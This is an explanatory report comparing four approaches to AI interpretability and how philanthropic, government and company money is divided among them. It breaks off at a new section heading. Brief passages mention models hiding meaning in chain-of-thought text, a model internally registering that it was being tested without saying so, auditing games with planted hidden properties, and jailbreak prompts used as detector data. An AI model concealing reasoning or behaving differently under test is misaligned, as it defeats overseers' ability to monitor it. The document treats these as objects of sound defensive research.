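# How Funders Should Divide Money Among Rival Approaches to AI Interpretability

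## The four approaches and the terms used to compare them

Interpretability is research that tries to explain or predict an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Engineers create a language model by training it on a vast amount of text, which sets billions of numbers (the model's weights) without anyone deciding what each one should do. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what those numbers do. Foundations and governments fund some of this work, partly because they hope it will help people notice when a model is about to behave dangerously.

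A funder has a fixed sum and applications from researchers who disagree about what a model's internals consist of. Some expect a long list of separate ingredients and propose sparse dictionary methods. Others expect curved shapes that such a list would break into pieces, and propose nonlinear or geometric methods. Researchers who favour circuit and causal methods doubt that a list of parts is much use until someone has traced how the model gets from question to answer. A fourth group thinks a reliable warning is more useful than an explanation and will arrive sooner, so they work on methods that don't require understanding the mechanism.

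The question "What day is three days after Friday?" can show how these approaches differ. To answer "Monday," a model must somehow represent "Friday" and "three" and combine them.

### How a model might store "Friday"

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer of the network then revises. These numbers are the model's activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the activations represent, for example that a word names a day, that the day is Friday, or that the sentence is in French.

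In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron, a single unit of the network whose output is one number. But early researchers found many neurons that did not fit this pattern, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offered an explanation: a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. The paper calls this superposition.

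One example in "Toy Models of Superposition" has five features and only two dimensions. If the features are present most of the time, the trained network represents the two most important at right angles to each other and drops the other three. If each feature is rare, the network keeps all five and points them at the corners of a regular pentagon. This causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along its neighbour's direction comes out at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even though the neighbour is off. The interference does little harm as long as two features seldom occur together, because the network can filter out small readings as noise. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

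Behind this picture stands the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space. In symbols, an activation *h* is a weighted sum

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

where each *w* is the direction of one feature and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present, with most of the *x*'s at zero for any given input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out a strong version, on which all features are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. A single counterexample sinks the strong version. The weak one is hard to refute at all, and they question whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

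Days of the week are the standard counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in calendar order around a circle. If each day had a separate direction instead, Friday could be no nearer to Saturday than to Tuesday. Reading the day off the circle takes two numbers together. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two features that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place would probably not be irreducible, since each could be a feature by itself.

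The circle is a curve that researchers draw between seven observed clusters of points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the model has seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle, and that the stretches between them represent nothing, neither a time of day nor uncertainty between two days. The example depends only on the circular order, which they do not dispute.

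A circle of days is compatible with superposition. Engels and colleagues restate the idea so that a model packs in many nearly perpendicular planes and other small subspaces as well as single directions. A more radical challenge is that superposition may not explain the messy neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence, and that flawed network designs and weak tools had made neurons look more jumbled than they were. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that their figures on how few neurons matter at a time came from a single model. The dispute is only weeks old, but it matters to funders because superposition is the main reason for building dictionaries.

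### What each approach would do with the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main tool of the dictionary approach, is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Training minimises the sum of the error in the rewritten activation and a penalty that grows with the number of entries in use. The SAE is trained without labels for the days, so researchers label the entries afterwards by running a great deal of text through the model and looking at which passages switch each entry on. For the word "Friday" they would hope to get a list like "day of the week, strongly; Friday, strongly; end of the working week, weakly". The approach is attractive because such a list can contain things nobody thought to look for. If the days lie on a circle, though, the list will not show it directly. Two entries could span the circle's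 plane, but both would have to be on for nearly every day, and the penalty discourages that. Training therefore tends to produce many entries that point at different places around the circle, and researchers have to notice that they belong together.

A geometric researcher looks for the circle itself. The general term for such a shape is a manifold, which here means a curved line or surface in activation space along which a feature such as a date or a count varies. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) take questions like the one about Friday, average the activations of all questions that share an answer, and fit a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then use the curve for steering, which ordinarily means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations.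 Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday moves the activations in a straight line across the inside of the circle, where the model's own activations seldom fall. Steering along the curve moves them through Tuesday and Wednesday. On this view, the researcher has to find the right shape, which then determines the right direction at each point.

Circuit and causal methods try to determine how the model gets from Friday to Monday, which neither a list nor a shape shows. The model might rotate three-sevenths of the way around the circle, or it might treat Friday as 5, add 3, get 8, and convert 8 back into a day. Both procedures give the right answer, so researchers cannot tell from the output which one the model uses. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple algorithm and a network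 respond alike when a researcher alters matching parts of each.

The test swaps part of the model's activations between runs. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain part holds the starting day. They run the model on "three days after Friday", copy that part, and paste it into a run on "two days after Tuesday". If the belief is right, the model should now answer "Sunday", two days after Friday. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) trains a search procedure to find the part and scores it by the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. A swap between different kinds of problem can distinguish the two ways the model might calculate the day. The researcher copies the model's internal state from the plain sum "5 + 3 =" into a question about weekdays. If the model adds ordinary numbers and converts the total to a day at the end, it should answer "Monday".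 If it moves around a circle of days instead, there is no reason to expect that answer.

Some methods work without identifying the model's mechanism. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. To build one for Friday, a researcher collects activations from sentences that do and do not concern Fridays, labels them, and fits a direction *w* and a threshold. The probe classifies an activation as "Friday" if its component along *w* exceeds the threshold. It does not show whether or how the model uses this information. Researchers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering ("Saturday, Sunday, Monday, so Monday"). This is quick and needs no mathematics, but the written reasoning may differ from what the model computed. Some researchers also train a second model to describe activations in words. All these methods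 are judged by whether their warnings or predictions turn out to be correct.

### Where the families blur

Most projects combine these approaches. Engels and colleagues used all four in one paper. They found their circle by clustering SAE entries, fitted a probe to it, and then altered the model's position on the circle to see whether its answers changed. Anthropic's attribution graphs, diagrams of which features contributed to which others on the way to an answer, are circuit work built from dictionary entries. Anthropic (2025) describes identifying the features first and then working out how they interact, so errors in the features carry over into the graph.

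Probes are hard to classify for a different reason. They read internals, as the explanatory methods do, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Feucht and colleagues warn that probes do not always find features that affect what the model does, so they test theirs by steering with them. A linear probe also relies on the same assumption as an SAE, that the property lies along a direction. Lee and colleagues list SAEs, probes and steering vectors as tools that researchers justify by appealing to the linear representation hypothesis. Evidence against that hypothesis would therefore weaken work in more than one family.

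Chain of thought is a marginal case of interpretability, since reading it takes no access to activations. The comparison includes it because it is a rival way to do the same job. The new work on neurons is harder to classify. It offers an alternative to the dictionary, but it fits best with circuits because it also traces how neurons feed one another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sort current tools differently, into learned features, directions, and models that describe activations in words, with neurons as the neglected remainder. Since no classification is clean, the practical test for a funder is what a proposal is meant to deliver: an inventory, a shape, an account of a computation that survives intervention, or a detector that works.

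### Terms for judging a result

Comparing such different products requires shared measures, and one of these is the black-box baseline, the best result obtainable without access to a model's weights or activations. To count as useful, an approach has to beat this baseline. For example, a probe that detects Friday in a sentence containing the word "Friday" adds nothing, because reading the sentence gives the same result.

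Researchers also want to know things they cannot yet measure, such as whether a future model is hiding its aims. They therefore use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. One demanding proxy task is the auditing game, a blinded test in which one team gives a model a hidden property and another team tries to find it. For example, the first team might train a model to give wrong answers only about Thursdays, then hand it over without saying what is wrong. Teams with an SAE, with probes or with only chat access to the model can all take part, so researchers can compare methods whose theories are not comparable.

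### Why complementary approaches still compete

The approaches help one another scientifically. The interpretability company Goodfire runs a research programme on what it calls neural geometry, yet its *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* recommends SAEs for decomposing activations, provided that researchers remember the limits of SAEs. The paper adds that geometry describes only the data structures, and that researchers must still explain the computations over them.

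Money and working time spent on one approach can't be spent on another. All twelve people who signed *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a causal study, also signed the manifold steering paper that appeared in the same month. That is good evidence that one team can do both kinds of work, but the time one of them spends fitting curves is still unavailable for swapping activations. The approaches also need different resources. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that SAEs, probes and steering vectors all require either a trained dictionary or labelled examples, while a model's own neurons require neither. A large public dictionary is useful to people who want dictionaries, but much less useful to everyone else if the field moves on to other methods.

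Research attention is already uneven. Lee and colleagues counted new papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The count includes papers that criticize the hypothesis, so it measures discussion rather than acceptance. Still, such growth raises the worry of lock-in, which occurs when a field stays with an approach because of past investment rather than its merits.

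A funder therefore has to think about the marginal grant, which is the next grant, valued by what it adds to what others already fund. Someone who considers dictionaries the most promising approach might still do more good by paying for geometry if other funders already support dictionaries well. Overlap between the approaches makes this value harder to estimate, because a grant for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and a grant for attribution graphs built on SAEs are closer to one bet than to two. The way a funder asks for work also matters a great deal. A request for proposals (RFP) is a public call that says what work a funder will pay for and on what terms. It can name a method, such as better SAEs, or it can name a problem, such as finding out why a particular model fails, and let applicants choose their tools.

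## Who pays for interpretability research and how the money is divided

Most published funding totals cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work, tests for dangerous capabilities and other work besides interpretability. AI companies and venture investors, who employ or back many of the researchers, seldom disclose what they spend on each kind of research. The evidence on how the money is divided is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from the research funders have asked for and rough counts of how many researchers work on each approach.

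### The philanthropic total

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of funding, puts its AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million. Longview Philanthropy comes next with $60 million. Schmidt Sciences, which also runs a contest for interpretability methods, gave about $10 million. The digest's entries for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, and more than 70% of that came from Coefficient Giving. The total is approximate because many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives through another.

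The digest's forecasts for 2026 are far higher: about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. If they are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to a little over half. None of these figures separates out interpretability, so a funder can't tell from them whether the field is well funded.

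### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million over five months in its 2025 request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and substantially more if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

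The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and put a dagger on three areas where it would set a high bar. The cluster closest to interpretability, "model transparency", was the largest, with seven areas, but only one of them got a star. Stars went to four of the five areas in the cluster on adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make a model break its rules.

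| Area under "model transparency" | Mark | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Any |
| Activation monitoring | None | No mechanism needed (probes) |
| Finding feature representations | None | Alternatives to dictionaries, including nonlinear ones |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Circuits, some geometry |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | No mechanism needed (chain of thought) |
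| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Any |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | None of the four |

White-box techniques use a model's weights or activations. The starred area was for applying them to a practical task, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Applicants could choose any white-box technique but had to compare it with the strongest black-box baseline. Open Philanthropy's reason was that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited and that it had seldom beaten black-box methods.

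Two starred areas in other clusters also bear on the choice between approaches. One concerned encoded reasoning, where a model hides meaning in the ordinary-looking words of its chain of thought. The other concerned using activations to estimate how likely a model is to do something too rare for random sampling to find. Neither these two areas nor the starred one on applications required researchers to fully explain a mechanism. Open Philanthropy was most willing to fund work that might be useful before anyone had such an explanation.

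Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the longer guide to the research areas, called sparse dictionary learning a significant breakthrough but also described its problems, including complicated feature geometry and errors that persisted as SAEs grew. Applicants under "finding feature representations" had to say which limitation of dictionary learning their project would address. The first suggested projects were searches for nonlinear representations. Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted to avoid an "overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape".

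That phrase is narrower in context. It comes from a passage about researchers who make small changes to an existing method to raise its score on an established metric. Open Philanthropy still allowed thoughtful modifications of SAEs but, other things being equal, preferred proposals that departed further from existing techniques. So in early 2025 the largest funder was already less inclined to fund more of the same dictionary work. It stated this preference within an unstarred area, and it gave neither geometry nor circuits an area of its own.

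A ranking in a request for proposals shows what the funder prefers, but the grants can look quite different because the funder can only choose among the proposals it receives. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew. It marked transparent architectures with a dagger partly because it doubted its ability to tell good proposals from bad ones in that area. I would give the eligibility rules more weight than the stars, since applicants who ignored the rules risked rejection.

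### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant works out at around £450,000.

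All of this money is for alignment, the wider problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Alignment Project listed interpretability among the areas it hoped to fund, as a way to detect hidden properties such as deception and to change a model's behaviour directly. But UK AISI announced no breakdown by field, so the number of interpretability grants and their split among the four approaches are unknown. If ten grants of average size went to interpretability, they would total £4.5 million, so the headline figure could greatly overstate the money for interpretability.

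None of the three projects that UK AISI chose to describe examines the internals of an existing model, so they don't suggest that interpretability gets a large share of the funding. In one, economists apply the theory of incentives to AI systems. Another tests a training method whose results should be easier to predict. In the third, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system whose parts communicate in natural language so that people can follow its reasoning.

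In its February announcement, UK AISI promised that applications for the fund's next round would open "this summer", and its *Our priority research areas* repeated the summer date. By August, the notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had changed to say that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Other funders should therefore treat the £27 million as a single round until UK AISI announces another.

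### American public money

The UK launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The US already had one public investment aimed at interpretability. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service run from Northeastern University. It lets researchers read and alter the activations of open models too large for their own machines. Researchers can use it to train probes or to test circuits by swapping activations, so the NSF did not have to choose between these methods.

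The White House made its call in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that DARPA, the military research agency, run a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA has since set up the programme and held a workshop with eight AI companies in January 2026. In June, its *AI Forge* (2026) set out five interpretability challenges for university teams. The first is to turn causal interpretability from small demonstrations into tests that let operators predict and audit a model's behaviour. DARPA complains that many current methods offer only correlations, a criticism that favours the circuit and causal approach over a bare list of features.

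In another of the five challenges, teams must find out why a system failed after a long series of steps, without access to its internals. This would not count as interpretability under a definition that requires looking inside the model. The remaining three concern automated explanations, the planning of AI agents, and the evaluation of scientific work by AI. No challenge is devoted to dictionaries or geometry, although a team could propose using either to meet one of the five.

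DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, according to its programme page, *AI Forge*. By autumn the application portal, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed a second set of nine challenges. Only two of them, predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them, came under interpretability. Some of the drop in interpretability challenges is relabelling, since the evaluation of scientific work had moved to a new heading. The programme page lists no budget or awards, so AI Forge is better evidence of what the government wants than of what it has spent.

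### Companies and investors

Much of the best-known interpretability work comes from inside AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at Meta or xAI. Safety staff of all kinds make up less than 5% of employees at the highest-ranked of these five companies and less than 1% at the lowest. Those are small shares of very large firms, and the staff have direct access to the internals of the newest closed models, which outside researchers usually lack.

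Venture capital now funds interpretability research too. Goodfire, whose work on neural geometry was discussed earlier, announced a $50 million investment round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and a further $150 million in February 2026. The first round alone was bigger than Open Philanthropy's planned budget for all 21 areas, though an investment round isn't comparable with a year of research grants because it pays for several years of salaries, computing and product development. A funder who looked only at grant databases would underestimate how much money geometry research receives.

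### How many people work on each approach

Arb Research also estimates how many full-time staff work on each research agenda. The table loosely matches these agendas to the four approaches. The last column gives the number of papers and posts that Arb Research listed for the year to November 2025.

| Approach | Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
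| Nonlinear or geometric | Representation structure and geometry | 10–50 | 13 |
| Circuit and causal | Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Circuit and causal | Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |
| No mechanism needed | Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 |
| No mechanism needed | Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| No mechanism needed | Chain of thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |

More people probably work on dictionaries than on geometry, but the two ranges meet at 50, so the dictionary group could be anywhere from the same size to ten times as large. Reverse engineering looks bigger than either. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because Arb Research lists each person under every agenda they contribute to. The overlap is worst where a funder would most like a clear answer. For example, Anthropic's main paper on circuit tracing appears under sparse coding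 because its circuits are built out of dictionary entries.

The survey was also done quickly, as its title indicates. The survey team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The team asked 50 researchers to check the draft, but a commenter from the company AE Studio still found three invented paper titles, attached to correct links, in the entry on the company's work. Coverage stops in November 2025, so the survey misses the revival of interest in neurons and most of Goodfire's work on geometry. Coefficient Giving paid for the survey.

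Headcounts are a poor stand-in for money because a company researcher with a large computing allowance can cost many times as much as a doctoral student. Arb Research did not collect funding totals, but it named the funders of most agendas. It lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", those of geometry as academic groups, the Astera Institute and Coefficient Giving, and those of causal abstraction as academic groups, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Causal abstraction is the only approach in the table with few people and no named philanthropic backer, although some of the academic groups may well have philanthropic or public grants.

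### What outside money can do that company money cannot

DARPA argues for public funding on the grounds that companies leave problems without an immediate commercial payoff "underfunded and under-explored". Its concern is military uses, but the argument also applies to parts of interpretability. A company has good reason to pay for a detector that helps prevent problems with its product, but much less reason to pay for a benchmark that might rank its own method below a rival's, or for an outside team that might fail to replicate its experiments. Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks in its call for proposals, and under "externalizing reasoning" it required proposals to go beyond what commercial researchers already had an incentive to do.

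Outside funders can also wait longer for results. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, but still invited proposals for it. Its call covered start-up money for new academic laboratories and general support for research nonprofits, both of which can continue a line of work after companies lose interest. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave SAEs lower priority in 2025, but a university group with a three-year grant could have kept working on them.

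Access to closed models is harder to buy. DARPA promises university teams computing power and models on the scale of those at the leading companies, and the Alignment Project offers computing credits, but researchers can study a closed model's internals only if its owner agrees. Outside funders can pay for work on open models, as the NSF did, or negotiate access as part of a joint programme.

Bargaining has a drawback, because it brings the companies in as funders. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. That needn't bias the choice of grants, but it makes the fund a less obvious source of money for research that might embarrass its backers. A philanthropist with no stake in an AI company is better placed to pay for that research. DARPA hopes that companies will take over its research directions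 once public money has made them less risky. That is a reason to spend public money early, before a company would have paid for the same work.

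## The case for continuing to fund sparse dictionary methods

Companies, governments and philanthropists have already funded a great deal of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so a funder considering another grant should ask what that work has achieved. SAEs became one of the most popular interpretability tools between 2023 and 2025. Researchers then compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and SAEs usually performed worse. Supporters reply that most of these tests involved things researchers already knew how to look for, and that SAEs are for finding things they don't yet know how to look for.

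### The training objective and its side effects

An SAE's encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength *x*ᵢ for every entry in the dictionary, setting most strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction *w*ᵢ and adds the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*.

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

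*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λN*

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between *h* and *ĥ*. *N* is the number of entries with a strength above zero. Researchers choose *λ*, which sets how much extra error is worth accepting to switch off one entry. Some designs penalise the sum of the strengths instead of *N*, and others keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

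Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (5, 1), and the dictionary has an entry for "Friday" with direction (1, 0) and one for "end of the working week" with direction (0, 1). The SAE can use both entries or drop the weaker one. Training could also produce a single merged entry that points along *h* and replaces both.

| Entries used | Squared error | *N* | Loss if *λ* = 0.5 | Loss if *λ* = 2 |
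|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" at 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Friday" at 5, "end of the working week" at 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Merged entry at about 5.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the two original entries and *λ* = 2, the objective is lower when "end of the working week" is dropped than when it is kept, even though the information was there. The merged entry gives the lowest value at either setting, so minimising the objective tends to merge ingredients that often occur together, which researchers call feature composition. A related fault is absorption, where a general entry such as "day of the week" stays off for Fridays because a more specific "Friday" entry activates instead. Anyone who used the general entry to find every mention of a day would miss the Fridays.

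### What supporters like about SAEs

SAEs need no labels, so researchers can train one even when they lack the examples of a behavior, such as sabotage, that they would need to train a probe. The method also works on large models. In May 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Anthropic also put 1,000 randomly selected features from each run online, as a reader pointed out in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This let outsiders look at typical features as well as the ones Anthropic highlighted.

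Later researchers can build on existing tools. Google DeepMind has released a set of dictionaries called Gemma Scope for its open Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the entries and their descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) count this infrastructure as a practical advantage over probes. They also see an advantage in principle, since a sparse autoencoder can break a judgement into many separate features while a probe gives only one direction.

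SAEs can also reveal things nobody was looking for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an example while building a detector for harmful requests as part of their work on *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). One of the best SAE entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector trained on that data could have learned to look for punctuation. The team was not sure it would have noticed this with probes alone.

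### How SAEs did against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues built the detector to find out whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if a dictionary contains the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few entries should pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. It should then generalize better than an ordinary probe to unfamiliar prompts. They trained both kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around a model's refusals. Others wrapped a harmful-looking text in an innocent request, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent requests.

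The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that a detector always rates a harmful prompt above a harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, scores on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, because the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

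Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. The probing results alone would not have persuaded them. They also considered disappointing results elsewhere, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge and AxBench, a steering comparison by Wu and colleagues. The steering evidence is more contested than the rest. Shallow Review's survey entry on this line of work, *Sparse Coding*, lists a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov titled "SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features".

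Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, which matters because detecting harmful intent might be a task that suits ordinary probes. Their tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a practitioner who chooses among five standard kinds of classifier by performance on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the final results. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results overall. SAE probes also made no meaningful improvement in the conditions where the researchers expected them to help, which were very few examples, lopsided classes and wrong labels. When the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe.

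In one of these failures, an SAE entry for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The entry responded to the English words more than to the idea. Anthropic's multilingual features show that some entries do work across languages, but a user can't tell which ones from their labels.

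Some apparent successes disappeared when the baselines improved. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could read the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say this pattern recurred throughout their work, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

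The two studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope dictionaries, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, which weakens the case for funding more new designs. However, Smith and colleagues thought the newest of the eight, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on absorption and composition.

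### Are the features really in the model?

In 2009 researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with SAEs, which can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. One possible reason is that text is made up of many rare ingredients, and a random network preserves enough of that structure for the SAE to find. If so, an entry that responds neatly to French may reflect the structure of French text and reveal very little about the model.

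According to Méloux and colleagues, probes and even some causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of randomised models, so funders shouldn't hold this weakness against SAEs alone. Funders could reasonably ask every applicant to run their method on a randomised copy of the model as a control.

SAEs are also inconsistent, as Paulo and Belrose reported in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two training runs can produce different dictionaries, there is little reason to treat either as the definitive list of what a model represents. This is a serious problem for people who hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones, but it matters less to someone who wants a few good leads, as long as they confirm each one some other way.

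Even the usual score for interpretability can mislead. Researchers typically ask a language model to describe each entry, test how well the description predicts when the entry switches on, and average the results over all entries. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most entries each respond to one pair of words, while a few incomprehensible entries do essentially all the reconstruction. Because this SAE would still get an excellent average score, they recommend giving more weight to entries that are on more often. A funder could ask for this weighted score in applications.

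### The reply that SAEs are for discovery

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Another reader in the same discussion imagined a model whose own concept of harm agrees with the human one 98% of the time. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while an SAE may find the model's. The SAE would then score worse, even though its concept better predicts the model's behaviour. This reader suggested testing SAEs on predicting that behaviour instead, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

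Nanda replied that a useful tool should work on important tasks, and that detecting harmful intent is one. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Still, Nanda agreed that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. The remaining disagreement is about how much discovery is worth and whether SAEs are the best way to do it.

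Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to controlling some part of a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolate it. Marks and colleagues had worked on a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and used gender as a shortcut. They removed the gender-related SAE entries by hand, without using any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought that removing SAE entries could help where no such simple fix exists.

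The record on discovery is mixed in the same way. One SAE entry that responded to ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, that entry did considerably better than an ordinary probe. But the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed the bad labels. In an auditing game that Marks worked on, searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

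Evidence from 2026 on unsupervised discovery mostly concerns rivals to SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that replaces the list of features with prose. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the method, like SAEs, needs no labels. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. On a benchmark that requires agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines.

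Marks is also a coauthor, so by then two people who had studied SAEs closely were working on an alternative. A fluent description can be wrong, and the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Their results mean that a funder can no longer assume SAEs are the only practical option when there are no labels, though they don't establish that prose is better than a dictionary for discovery.

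### The challenge from plain neurons

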